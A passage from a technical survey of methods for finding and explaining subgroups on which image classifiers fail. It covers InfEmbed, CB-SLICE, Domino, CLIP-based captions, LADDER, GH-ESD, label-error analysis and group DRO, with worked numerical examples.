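which has 100 numbers in most of the experiments. The product of two of these vectors, μ(z′) · μ(z), is the approximate influence of z′ on z.

If two test images a and b have similar vectors, their influence lists must also be similar, because

the sum over all training images of (I(z′, a) − I(z′, b))² ≤ C ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖²,

where C is the sum of the squared lengths of the training images' vectors. InfEmbed can therefore run k-means on the short vectors. The guarantee works in only one direction, so two images with similar lists may still have quite different vectors and end up in separate clusters.

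#### How influence relates to feature distance

Wang and colleagues also work out what makes two images similar when only the final layer's weights count. Leaving out the Hessian, the product of the two gradients is

(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′).

Here x and x′ are the penultimate-layer features of the two images, y and y′ are their true labels written as lists of zeros with a single one, and p and p′ are the predicted probabilities. Similar features make the product large only if the network also made similar errors on both images.

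Suppose a network misses two collapsed lungs, giving the correct class a probability of 0.1 each time. The error part of the product is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62. For a missed collapse and an equally confident false alarm, the error part is −1.62, so the images count as opposites even if their features are identical. For two images that the network gets right with a probability of 0.99, it is 0.0002. PlaneSpot also combines features with the classifier's confidence, but it needs a weight to balance the two, while the influence formula already determines the balance.

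A cluster can still contain correct predictions. InfEmbed scales its cluster centers to the same length and assigns each image to the center with which its vector has the largest dot product. The assignment therefore depends on the vector's direction, not its length. A correctly classified image of a collapsed lung can join a cluster of images in which the network missed one if their vectors point the same way.

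#### Finding the training images at fault

For a slice with low accuracy, InfEmbed sums the vectors of the slice's images and finds the training images whose vectors have the most negative dot product with that sum. Wang and colleagues call these the slice's opponents. According to the estimate, these training images raised the loss on the slice the most.

Wang and colleagues searched for slices in ImageNet using a version of the method that keeps dividing the images into three clusters until it finds groups of at least 25 images that the network classifies with at most 40% accuracy. For a ResNet-18 with an overall accuracy of about 70%, it found 25 such slices. The network classified 34.9% of the 954 images in them correctly.

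One slice contained mostly sidewinders, a kind of snake, which the network often mistook for horned vipers. Its opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another slice combined vine snakes with analog clocks, and all the opponents shown contained a clock hand, which is long and thin like the snake. In other slices, the opponents showed problems with the labels. The network classified wedding gowns as "groom", and the opponents were photographs labeled "groom" that also showed a gown. Two ImageNet classes were different names for the same swimsuit.

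These examples suggest plausible reasons for the errors. For simplicity, though, Wang and colleagues searched for opponents among the test images and treated them as if the network had trained on them. Because test images had no effect on the network, the results show what kind of training image could have caused the errors but don't identify the actual images that did.

In an experiment with X-rays used for estimating bone age, researchers did search the training data. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur, each in a separate run, to every training image in one of five age groups. They left the test images unmarked, so a network that relied on the mark should fail on that age group. In all three runs, the worst slice consisted of images from that age group, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the mark.

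The 80% figure does not isolate the effect of the mark, because every training image in the age group had the mark and no other image did. The opponents could have come from that group for some other reason. The mark is still a likely explanation, since training images don't usually harm predictions for their own class. A stronger test would mark only some of the images in the group and check whether the opponents came mainly from those.

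As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, someone investigating an unfamiliar failure would still have to look at the opponents and decide which of their properties matters. The held-out images must also include examples of the failure, or no cluster can contain it.

#### What InfEmbed approximates

The influence formula assumes that training reached a minimum and that removing one image changes the weights only slightly. Training a large network usually stops before reaching an exact minimum, so the estimated effect of retraining may differ from the actual effect.

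The Hessian is a larger problem. The ImageNet analysis used only the last layer and the last block of convolutional layers, but these have 8.9 million weights, so their Hessian would have about 79 trillion entries. InfEmbed avoids writing out the full matrix by running 500 steps of an algorithm that looks for the directions in which the loss curves most. It uses only part of the training data for this and keeps 100 directions.

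InfEmbed keeps the directions with the highest curvature, but the influence formula divides by the curvature, so it gives those directions the least weight and the flat directions that InfEmbed discards the most. The approximation can be accurate if the images' gradients lie mostly in the directions it keeps, but otherwise it could lose a large part of the influence. Wang and colleagues report that InfEmbed finds more planted failures than PlaneSpot, so the vectors can be useful for grouping even if they do not accurately predict the effect of retraining.

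### Clustering by the concepts that went wrong

A person has to interpret both heatmaps and opponents. *CB-SLICE* avoids this step because its networks predict named concepts before the class. In these networks, called concept bottleneck models, a concept encoder converts an image into probabilities for concepts such as "medium size" or "lake background", and a label predictor calculates the class from those probabilities alone. A person can change a concept's value and see exactly how the predicted class changes.

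CB-SLICE uses only held-out images that the model misclassified. It first looks for the concepts with the most effect on the predicted class. If a concept has a predicted probability of c, CB-SLICE sets the value to 0 and then to 1, and calculates

T = (1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁.

D₀ and D₁ measure how much the class probabilities change in each case. CB-SLICE averages T over the misclassified images of each class and keeps the concepts with the highest averages.

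This score can overlook confident mistakes. Suppose the encoder gives "chest drain" a probability of 0.99 for an X-ray without one. Setting the value to 1 changes almost nothing, and setting it to 0 would correct the mistake but has a weight of only 0.01. If the encoder makes the same confident mistake on most of the misclassified images, CB-SLICE may drop the concept that caused the errors.

CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), of the selected concepts. Two additional terms favor clusters whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. A cluster can then represent a specific error, such as the encoder wrongly identifying birds as medium-sized. CB-SLICE describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

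#### Wrong concepts and rare combinations

This can distinguish two kinds of failure. In one, the encoder gets a concept wrong. In Waterbirds, CB-SLICE found a cluster of land birds that the model had classified as water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the dataset were water birds, so the concept was strong evidence for the wrong class. The background contributed, since nearly all the medium-sized birds by a lake were water birds. But it was not sufficient to cause the error, as the model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. Someone who knew only that background and class are spuriously correlated in Waterbirds could easily have blamed the background for the whole failure.

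In the other kind of failure, the encoder gets the main concepts right, but they rarely appeared together in the label predictor's training data. To test this, the researchers made images of two digits from 0 to 3, with their sum as the label, and colored 90% of the images of two 1s red. The model misclassified images of two 1s that were not red, even though it recognized both digits. Adding more images of that combination might correct the error, but improving the concept labels would not. Such cases contradict the paper's initial claim that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions.

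The search also found a failure that the researchers had not planted. The model often read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave a sum of 5 instead of 6.

CB-SLICE recovered known failing groups better than most competing methods in its own tests, but someone has to choose the concepts and label the training images with them, either by hand or automatically with some errors. The Waterbirds experiment used 112 concepts for parts of birds, plus the background. If the list of concepts leaves out chest drains, no cluster can have "drain" in its description. Schema completion has the same limitation, because experts can test only the subclasses they have listed.

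With concept labels, a developer can also count the errors for each concept directly. But the 112 bird concepts form 6,216 pairs and far more combinations of three or four, so an algorithm that narrows the search is still useful. The developer can then easily use the labels to measure the error rate on all the images with a given combination, including those the model classifies correctly.

The need for a special architecture may be the greater obstacle. A hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier would also have to train a concept bottleneck model. The new model could fail on different images, and its explanations would apply only to its own errors.

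### Clusters at several layers and sparse features

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) run k-means separately on the outputs of several layers of an ordinary network and record which cluster each image falls into at each layer. An image in cluster 0 at the first chosen layer and cluster 1 at the next three has the path 0→1→1→1. The idea is that the network reached its predictions in a similar way for images with the same path.

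The researchers tested this with a planted spurious cue. They trained a network on cats and dogs from CIFAR-10 and added a colored patch to 90% of the images, usually red for cats and blue for dogs. The network was 96.5% accurate when test images followed the same pattern, but only 54% accurate when the colors were random. Three paths accounted for nearly all of the 10,000 images analyzed:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch color |
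|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The first two paths followed patch color (blue or red) more closely than the type of animal (dog or cat). Across the two paths, 93 images showed the less common animal for their path, but only seven lacked the path's usual patch color. At least 86 of those 93 images must therefore have had the usual color.

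Clustering the last layer alone would have given the same result, because that layer puts the three groups into separate clusters (1, 0 and 2). Kroeger and Bindschaedler also knew which cue to look for when they compared the paths with patch colors.

Earlier layers mattered more in a network that classified hair color in CelebA. Two paths that ended in "blond" differed only at the first of the four layers. One contained mainly dark-blond women against warm-colored backgrounds, and several brown-haired people whom the network classified as blond. The other contained platinum-blond people against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the 32 images shown. The warm background may have caused the errors, but warm light can also make brown hair look blond to a person. Kroeger and Bindschaedler saw these patterns in small samples and did not compare error rates. They describe the paths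 as showing correlation, not causation.

Sparse autoencoders separate the patterns mixed together in a network's features instead of grouping whole images. A single feature in an ordinary network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the network's feature vector from a much longer list of new features, only a few of which can be active at once. This restriction encourages each new feature to represent one recognizable pattern.

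Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, studied seven ImageNet classes with known spurious cues. For each class, they took one image that contained the cue and traced which sparse features contributed most to the prediction. For a freight car, these included features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti was the spurious cue, because it often appears on freight cars in ImageNet.

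They then switched off the feature for the spurious cue in each class. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The network became better at distinguishing images of the class from images that contained only the cue, with the average AUC rising from 0.854 to 0.904. A single image was enough to find a feature that affected many other images. But the researchers already knew which classes had a problem and what the cue was, so they did not test whether the method could find unknown cues.

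Switching off one sparse feature may also have little effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studied eight features of an aircraft classifier, using the 50 image patches that activated each feature most. Switching off a feature everywhere in the image never changed the predicted class. Blurring the area around the patch changed it in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5% for a random area. The classifier clearly used what was in those areas, but the evidence was probably spread over several sparse features. A developer who tested the features one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

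## Using another model's features and describing the failing group in words

A developer can also search for failing groups in an external embedding, which is the feature space of a different, pretrained model. The developer runs held-out images through both models and looks for regions of that space where the classifier is often wrong. Researchers disagree about which model's features work better.

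Subclasses with different accuracies must differ to some extent in the classifier's own features, because everything that affects a prediction passes through them. An external embedding might not separate these subclasses. For example, a model trained on everyday photographs might compute nearly the same features for a chest X-ray with a drain and one without. It might also separate images by details that the classifier does not use, such as the lettering at the edge of the film.

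An external embedding can help because the classifier may have discarded whatever its mistakes have in common. For example, if a network detects only the drain, its features may not separate untreated patients from healthy ones, while another model's features may. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) add in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* that a network can memorize unusual training images. If its training set contains only a few older women, the features it computes for them may differ greatly from those it computes for older women in new images. Their search method worked less well in the classifier's features than in an external embedding.

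### Two comparisons of own and external features

A 2022 revision of *No Subclass Left Behind*, whose figures differ slightly from the original's, compares GEORGE's usual clusters with clusters of BiT features. BiT, a network pretrained on a very large number of images, gives each image 2,048 features. The researchers then trained a new classifier with each set of clusters, minimizing the average loss on whichever cluster currently had the highest loss. The table shows the results on CelebA, where the difficult subclass is blond men.

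| Groups used in training | Precision for blond men | Recall for blond men | Worst-subclass accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | – | – | 40.3% | 95.7% |
| Clusters of the classifier's own features | 0.14 | 0.88 | 53.7% | 94.6% |
| Clusters of BiT features | 0.93 | 0.68 | 87.3% | 91.5% |
| True subclass labels | – | – | 89.3% | 92.8% |

Out of 1,000 blond faces, the best BiT cluster would contain about 41 men and 3 women, so anyone looking through it would notice that nearly all of them were men. The BiT clusters also gave a better estimate of the ordinary classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass. The true accuracy was 40.3%, and the BiT clusters gave an estimate of 33.9%, while clusters from the classifier's own features gave 56.7%.

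However, this comparison was unfair to the classifier's own features. On CelebA, GEORGE reduced them to a single number, the loss component, while the BiT clusters used all 2,048 features. The paper acknowledges that clustering on the loss component is close to just picking out the images the network got wrong. Plumb and colleagues made two-dimensional maps from a CelebA classifier's own features, and these did separate blond men from blond women. The low precision may therefore be due to information that GEORGE discarded, not information that the classifier failed to represent.

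On Waterbirds, the skin lesions and the handwritten digits, BiT's features did worse than the classifier's own. They never produced a separate cluster for the rare 8s, perhaps because digits look so unlike BiT's training images.

A developer without subclass labels would have trouble knowing which features to use. GEORGE chooses between sets of clusters by their silhouette score, and BiT had a much lower score on every dataset, so GEORGE would have rejected the features that worked best on CelebA. The researchers suggest labeling the subclasses of a small set of images and using those labels to choose, but this requires knowing at least some of the subclasses in advance.

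*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison, using hundreds of classifiers with known failing groups and changing only the features used in the search. For each known group, it measured what share of the ten top-ranked images in the best-matching slice belonged to that group. On photographs, this share was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifiers' own features than with BiT or with CLIP, which was trained on both images and text.

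The gap was much smaller for classifiers that relied on a spurious cue. On chest X-rays, the classifiers' own features were again competitive for spurious cues, but they did worst when the failing subclass was rare or had many wrong labels. This makes sense because a classifier that relies on drains must represent them in its features, while one that has seen very few images of a subclass may never have learned to recognize it. GEORGE's results on Waterbirds and the skin lesions, which both contain a spurious cue, also fit this pattern. The rare 8s are an exception, since the classifier's own features isolated them well.

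The classifiers in this comparison were small networks trained from random weights for at most ten epochs. Many classifiers used in practice start from pretrained weights and might have richer features of their own, so the 15-point gap may not apply to them.

### CLIP

CLIP places images and text in the same feature space. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with accompanying text.

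Training uses batches of N matching pairs. Let uᵢ be the vector for image i and vⱼ the vector for text j, both scaled to length 1. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(uᵢ · vᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ · vⱼ / t) ],

where the sum runs over all N texts in the batch and t is a constant that controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between them. The loss is low only if the image is much closer to its own text than to the other texts. A matching loss does the same for each text and the N images.

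After training, the dot product u · v measures how well any piece of text fits any image, even one that nobody has captioned. A program can therefore search for a phrase that fits a whole slice. Training favors features that help match images to their texts, so CLIP may be worse at representing properties that people seldom write about.

CLIP is a poor choice for specialized images such as X-rays. For these, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a similar model on 89,651 chest X-rays and their radiology reports.

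### Domino's clusters and captions

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues introduce, fits a mixture of clusters to three things at once: the image's CLIP vector z, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. It maximizes

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over the images and j over the clusters. P(j) is the cluster's share of the images, and P(zᵢ | j) is a bell-shaped cloud with its own width along each coordinate. The last two factors are the frequencies of the image's label and of its prediction within the cluster. The exponent γ sets how much these two count compared with the position in CLIP space, and the researchers used γ = 10.

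Domino needs the exponent γ because small differences across an embedding's many coordinates can together outweigh a large difference in the classifier's predictions. Domino reduces large embeddings to 128 coordinates. Suppose each coordinate of an image is 5% more probable in cluster A than in cluster B. Together they make the image about 515 times as probable in A. Suppose also that the classifier's prediction for this image has a frequency of 0.3 in A and 0.9 in B, and that the two clusters are otherwise equal. With γ = 1, the odds still favor A by about 172 to 1. With γ = 10, the factor of 3 in favor of B becomes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and the odds favor B by about 115 to 1. A large γ therefore produces clusters with consistent errors, though their images may have less in common.

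Unlike Spotlight, which uses only the loss, Domino can distinguish a missed collapse from a false alarm. It starts each cluster from images with a single combination of label and prediction, such as missed collapses, so each cluster tends to contain one kind of error.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those whose average predictions differ most from their average labels. If 90% of a cluster's patients have a collapsed lung but the classifier predicts a collapse for only 20%, the difference is |0.2 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1| = 1.4. This measure can miss errors that cancel out. If half the patients in a cluster had a collapsed lung and the classifier was wrong about every patient, half the predictions would still be positive, and the difference would be 0. Such a cluster is unlikely because Domino starts from a single kind of error.

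Domino needs a long list of candidate phrases to describe a slice. For CelebA, the researchers wrote 30 templates for describing a photo of a person, used a language model to fill in the blanks 100,000 times, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For ImageNet, they put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For X-rays, they used text from physicians' reports.

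Domino then averages the CLIP vectors in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose vector v has the largest dot product with the result:

v · (slice average − class average).

Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of bird pictures would usually be some version of "a photo of a bird". In 35% to 41% of the tests on photographs, the top phrase out of thousands was the name of the known failing group or a synonym for it. But some phrase always has the largest dot product, so Domino returns a phrase even for a slice of unrelated mistakes.

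Domino needs only the classifier's predictions, so unlike methods that use the classifier's own features, it can examine a commercial classifier whose internals the developer cannot access.

### Failure as a direction

Jain and colleagues also work in CLIP space, but they look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they take held-out images and train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict whether the classifier got each image right. An SVM of this kind finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points while keeping the points as far from the boundary as possible. It gives each image the value

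f(z) = w · z + b,

which is positive on the side of the correct predictions and negative on the side of the mistakes. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, so −w is the direction in which images become harder for the classifier.

The same vector can rank captions. Let r be the CLIP vector for a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and c the vector for a more specific one, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". The score of the specific caption is

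w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖.

The subtraction isolates what the extra words add. The lowest-scoring caption describes the hard images, and the highest-scoring one describes the easy images.

The main test used a classifier that labels faces as old or young, trained on CelebA images selected so that most of the old faces were men's and most of the young faces were women's. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVMs marked as likely mistakes. Domino and ranking images by the classifier's confidence both picked out these groups less consistently. The captions with the most extreme scores also pointed to gender.

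This test was favorable because the held-out images were balanced by age and gender, and the candidate captions included gender. A developer who didn't suspect gender would have no reason to balance the images this way. The researchers also tried unbalanced sets.

In another test, the researchers removed most of the training images of one subclass from each of the 20 classes in CIFAR-100. The lowest-scoring caption named the depleted subclass in 80% of the classes. Each class had only five candidate captions, one for each subclass, so chance would give 20%.

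If the mistakes have nothing in common, the SVM cannot predict them on images it was not trained on. A developer who sees low accuracy on those images therefore knows not to take the caption seriously. Domino's captions come with no such check. In the face experiment, the SVM's accuracy on these images rose as the correlation between age and gender in the training data got stronger.

However, a straight boundary can represent only one pattern per class. If a classifier failed on both very dark and very bright pictures of cats, no single brightness cutoff would separate the mistakes from the correct predictions. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class can have several kinds of failure and that their method finds only the most prominent one.

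They also examined a classifier that detects effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Among patients without an effusion, the images that the SVM marked as hardest were darker and blurrier than usual. The researchers suspected that the patient's position was the cause. Most images in the collection were taken with the X-rays passing through the patient from back to front, but 38% of those without an effusion were taken from front to back, which usually gives a less clear picture and is common for patients too ill to stand. The front-to-back images made up 55% of the mistakes and 60% of the images that the SVM marked. These figures imply that the classifier was wrong on about 18% of the front-to-back images and 9% of the others.

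The SVM marked 28% of the images as likely mistakes, but the classifier was wrong on fewer than 13%, so it got at least half of the marked images right. The SVM is meant to find a kind of image that the classifier gets wrong more often, and the classifier still gets many images of that kind right, so marking them is not necessarily a fault. The front-to-back position came from the hospital's records, so the higher error rate doesn't depend on the accuracy of the SVM or CLIP.

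On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have no such records, the researchers checked each caption by measuring accuracy on the test images closest to it in CLIP space. Accuracy was lower near the captions for hard images than near those for easy ones. But the researchers had used the SVM to choose hard-image captions whose vectors pointed toward the mistakes, so images close to those vectors would probably be hard even if the captions described them badly. The researchers also checked that the nearest CIFAR-10 images matched their captions visually.

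### Translating the classifier's own features

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, try to keep the classifier's own features and still describe failures in words. Their method learns a function π that converts the classifier's feature vector for an image into an approximation of the vector that CLIP, or a medical equivalent, gives the same image. For each class, it then calculates

Δ = (average of π over the correctly classified images) − (average of π over the misclassified images).

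The method retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences whose vectors have the largest dot products with Δ. The sentences come from automatic captions for photographs and from radiology reports for chest X-rays, though the reports need not be about the patients in the images. The retrieved sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack.

A language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, reads the sentences without seeing any images. It proposes properties that the classifier may depend on and writes several test sentences for each. An image's similarity to the average of these test sentences indicates whether the image has the property. Images with low similarity form a slice if their error rate is at least 10% higher than the class's error rate.

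For a classifier that detects collapsed lungs, several of the top sentences mentioned chest tubes, and the language model proposed tubes as a property. The classifier was right on about 98% of the images that the method judged to have a tube and 31% of the others. The language model can also combine details across sentences. In an artificial dataset where one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red box, it identified the position of the boxes as the cue. A list of the objects in each image would not have revealed this.

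The gap between 98% and 31% probably overstates the effect of tubes. The method retrieves sentences that point from the mistakes toward the correct predictions, and the test sentences are based on them, so an image with low similarity to the test sentences is more likely to be a mistake regardless of what they describe. Separating the two effects would require a check against images that people had labeled for tubes.

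Ghosh and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the language model patient records and image-file data instead of sentences. For a mammogram classifier, the language model proposed age as a factor, and accuracy differed by 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients. This gap was calculated from recorded ages, so the way the method chose its hypothesis could not have created it.

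### Proposing failures first and testing them afterwards

*GH-ESD* writes descriptions of possible failures and then tests whether the model's errors fit them, whereas the usual order is to find a group first and then describe it. The method uses the model's mistakes but not its features. It was developed for object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture, but the paper also tests it on classifiers.

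A language model generates the descriptions in two ways. Given a short account of the task, it lists conditions that are likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle at night. It also forms hypotheses from details that recur when a vision-language model describes objects in a sample of the images.

The vision-language model then judges how well each object fits each hypothesis. If its internal scores for answering "yes" and "no" are a and b, the match is

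c = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

To test a hypothesis, the method checks whether errors become more frequent as c rises. It keeps the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by c, and fits a straight line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows. The hypothesis passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. One plausible hypothesis, that the detector had trouble with very distant cars, failed because it showed no consistent trend.

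Taking the steepest of many lines makes it easy for chance to produce a positive result. The paper gives five objects as an example of a minimum window size. If five objects had matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector was wrong only on the last, the slope would be 20, a hundred times the threshold. Larger windows would reduce this problem. The paper also tries a rank correlation, which measures how consistently errors increase with the match, and requires it to be at least 0.5 with a p-value below 0.05. The results held up after a correction for testing many hypotheses. This test is more convincing and recovered the known failures about as well as the original one.

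Another weakness is that both tests ignore objects with a match below 0.5. If the detector missed 40% of all partly hidden bicycles, no matter how well they fitted the description, and only 5% of the rest, the error rate would not rise with c above 0.5. The method could then reject a real failure.

On a set of detection failures defined by three computer vision researchers, an average of 73% of the ten best-matching objects belonged to the correct failure. With only the language model's general knowledge, the figure was 62%, and with only the hypotheses drawn from the data, it was 21%. General knowledge probably did well because experts and language models expect similar things to be difficult. It may help less with a peculiarity of one dataset, such as a tag in the corner of horse photographs.

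The hypotheses did describe relationships well, such as bicycles partly hidden by a person and dumpsters that look like trucks. HiBug2, a competing method, labels each object with tags and searches for combinations with many errors. It produced 3,666 combinations, and a language model judged 36% of them relevant to a known failure, compared with 74% of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses.

### How a caption can mislead

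A caption can only name a property that the embedding represents and the available text can express. The classifier may have responded to something else that tends to occur with the named property.

Suppose a classifier fails on blurred photographs of dogs. In the failing slice, 90% of the images are blurred and 60% are outdoors, compared with 10% and 30% in the whole class. Being outdoors moves an image by 0.5 along one direction in CLIP space, blur moves it by only 0.1 along another, and the phrases "outdoors" and "blurred" point exactly along these directions. Domino's score is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for "outdoors" and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "blurred". The caption would be "outdoors", although blur distinguishes the slice much more clearly and causes the errors. A developer who trusted the caption might add sharp outdoor photographs to the training set without fixing the failure.

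Translating the classifier's own features does not remove this risk. Suppose a classifier represents only whether the background contains water, and boats appear in 30% of the pictures with water and 1% of the others. A translation into CLIP space that minimizes the average squared error would give every picture with water a "boat" value of 0.30 and every other picture 0.01. Boats would then seem to help the classifier, even though it cannot detect them. Ghosh and colleagues' method listed boats and lakes for a classifier trained on Waterbirds. It also found that the classifier was right on 97.3% of flying water birds and 68.6% of the others. The background is the known spurious cue in this dataset, so "flying" could be a separate weakness or another stand-in for water. Comparing flying and perched birds on the same background would help settle this.

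A direction in CLIP space is also ambiguous because it has two ends. For tench, a freshwater fish in ImageNet, Jain and colleagues interpret the direction as sensitivity to a person holding the fish. But the same direction could run from fish in people's hands to fish underwater, and the underwater images could be the difficult ones, as they seemed to be for the classifier that Plumb and colleagues tested. Jain and colleagues studied a different classifier, which may have depended on the person, but a caption that mentions only the person isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

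## From a failing group to the cause of its errors

A slice shows where a classifier's errors are concentrated, but several causes can produce the same slice. A classifier may miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain because it relies on the drain, because the collapses are small, because the training set contains too few untreated patients, or because some labels are wrong and the lung had already re-expanded. More X-rays of untreated patients could help if such patients are rare in the training set, but would do little if the labels are wrong.

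Each cause tends to leave its own signs, and for each there is a test that changes something and measures the effect.

| Possible cause | Typical signs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | Few similar training images; many more errors on new images than on training images | Add examples or give them more weight, then retrain |
| Resemblance to another class | Most errors go to that one class, even on training images | Retrain with more weight on the subclass and see whether the other class loses as much as the subclass gains |
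| Missing or misleading spurious cue | Misses where the cue is absent, false alarms where it is present | Edit the cue in or out, or compare images that differ in the cue but are otherwise alike |
| Wrong labels | The "wrong" predictions look right to a person | Have people relabel a sample without seeing the original labels |
| Subtle features | More errors as the sign of the class gets smaller or fainter | Have experts read the same images, then retrain with sharper images or a larger network |

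Both the causes of errors and their signs overlap. For example, water birds on land are rare in the Waterbirds training set and also lack the usual water background. These facts are connected, because a background is a useful cue only when exceptions to it are rare.

### Errors that come from the labels

Checking the labels first is sensible. If they are wrong, the classifier may not have failed, and retraining on them could make it worse.

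*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduced a program that sorts a model's errors by type and applied it to 962 models. The program first removes errors caused by two kinds of label fault. Some ImageNet classes overlap, so it accepts "tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, for a photograph labeled "African elephant". Other photographs show several things, such as an ox in front of a barn and a fence, but have only one label. For these, the program accepts any class on a fuller list of labels that people compiled for each image.

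Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's errors, and the share grew as models became more accurate. A panel of experts had earlier manually reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by two very accurate models and found that 298 (44%) were correct, ambiguous or the result of a problem with the original label.

The program then sorts the remaining errors in order of increasing severity:

- The model confuses two similar classes, such as a French horn and a cornet. The researchers defined 161 groups of similar classes by hand.
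- The main object has no ImageNet class, so the model picks a related one. For example, a photograph of butterflyfish has the label "coral reef", and the model predicts "rock beauty", a similar fish.
- The object is an unusual example of its class.
- The model predicts something that often appears alongside what the image shows, such as "ski" for a person in a ski mask in the mountains. The program counts this as a spurious correlation.

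Confusion between similar classes accounted for up to 88% of the remaining errors on animals and other organisms, and up to 50% on man-made objects. Any errors not attributed to a cause remain unexplained.

The program is much better at identifying errors caused by similar classes than errors caused by spurious cues. For one model, experts had assigned a cause to 378 errors. The program left 62 of these unexplained and gave the same cause as the experts for 73.1% of the other 316. However, 192 of the 231 matches were confusions between similar classes. Another 12 were unusual examples, which the program had taken from the experts' list. It matched the experts on only 7 of the 52 errors that they blamed on spurious cues. This is partly by design, because the program chooses the least severe cause that fits and checks for spurious cues last.

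It also searches only for cues whose presence leads to the wrong class. Its definition excludes errors caused by a cue's absence, such as when a classifier misses an untreated collapsed lung because there is no chest drain.

Most datasets don't come with a fuller list of labels, but people can relabel a sample. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) noticed that a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 often confused the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby, so they asked 31 people to label the validation images from these classes. These people made fewer errors than the network but confused boys, girls and babies in similar ways. One image labeled "man" shows a man holding a baby.

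When the researchers showed people some images a second time, people changed their answer 17% of the time. Few of these changes were careless clicks, since participants found at most two such mistakes among 100 of their own answers. Many errors on these images therefore come from blurry pictures and vague categories, and more training images of the same kind would probably not remove them.

### Rarity and inherent difficulty

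If the labels are right, a subclass can still fail because it is rare or because it is hard. *No Subclass Left Behind* separates the two with an example in which each class consists of two Gaussian clouds of points, one common and one rare. The points have two features, and the clouds have these centers:

| | Common subclass | Rare subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | (4, 4) | (−4, 2) |
| Class B | (−4, −4) | (4, −2) |

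The rare subclass makes up a fraction α of its class, and every cloud also has standard deviation α. A linear classifier predicts class A if the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive.

When α is small, the second feature is positive for nearly all of class A and negative for nearly all of class B, so a classifier that used only this feature would get almost every example right. The first feature works like a spurious cue, because its sign matches the class in the common subclasses but not in the rare ones.

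Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, here with a limit on the length of the weight vector. As α approaches 0, the common subclasses dominate the average, and the weights approach the direction (1, 1), which puts the boundary as far from the common clouds as possible. The score is then 4 + 4 = 8 at the center of A's common subclass but −4 + 2 = −2 at the center of its rare one, so the classifier gets nearly all of the rare subclass wrong.

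Minimizing the loss on the worst subclass gives the direction (−1, 4) instead. The scores are now −4 + 16 = 12 for the common subclass and 4 + 8 = 12 for the rare one, and the classifier is almost always right on both. Ordinary training failed on the rare subclass because it contributed so little to the average loss, not because it was hard to classify.

How rare the subclass must be depends on the limit on the weights. If R is the greatest allowed length and the scatter is negligible, the classifier gets most of the rare subclass wrong when

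α / (1 − α) < 0.8 / (1 + e^(5.37R)).

With R = 1, the failure appears only when the rare subclass makes up less than 0.4% of its class, compared with about 5% when R = 0.5. Larger weights reduce the loss on the common images almost to zero, so most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones and training begins to correct the errors on them.

Sohoni and colleagues define inherent difficulty as the lowest error on the worst subclass that any model of a given type can reach, however much data it has. Suppose there is only one feature, and its values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in class B and in each subclass of A. Class B is centered at 0, and the two subclasses of A are centered at 1 and 6. A cutoff at 0.5 correctly classifies 69% of class B, 69% of the nearer subclass of A and nearly all of the farther one. Moving the cutoff to 0 raises accuracy on the nearer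 subclass to 84% but lowers accuracy on class B to 50%.

More examples of the nearer subclass would only move the cutoff. To improve on 69% for both, a developer would need images that contain more information, such as sharper X-rays. In other cases the images already contain enough information, and a more capable model could use it.

### Retraining as a test

If a failure comes from rarity, giving the rare subclass more weight in training should reduce it. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, does this automatically. It replaces the average loss over all images with the average loss in the worst group, and chooses the network that minimizes

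max over groups g of (1/n_g) × (sum of the losses in group g),
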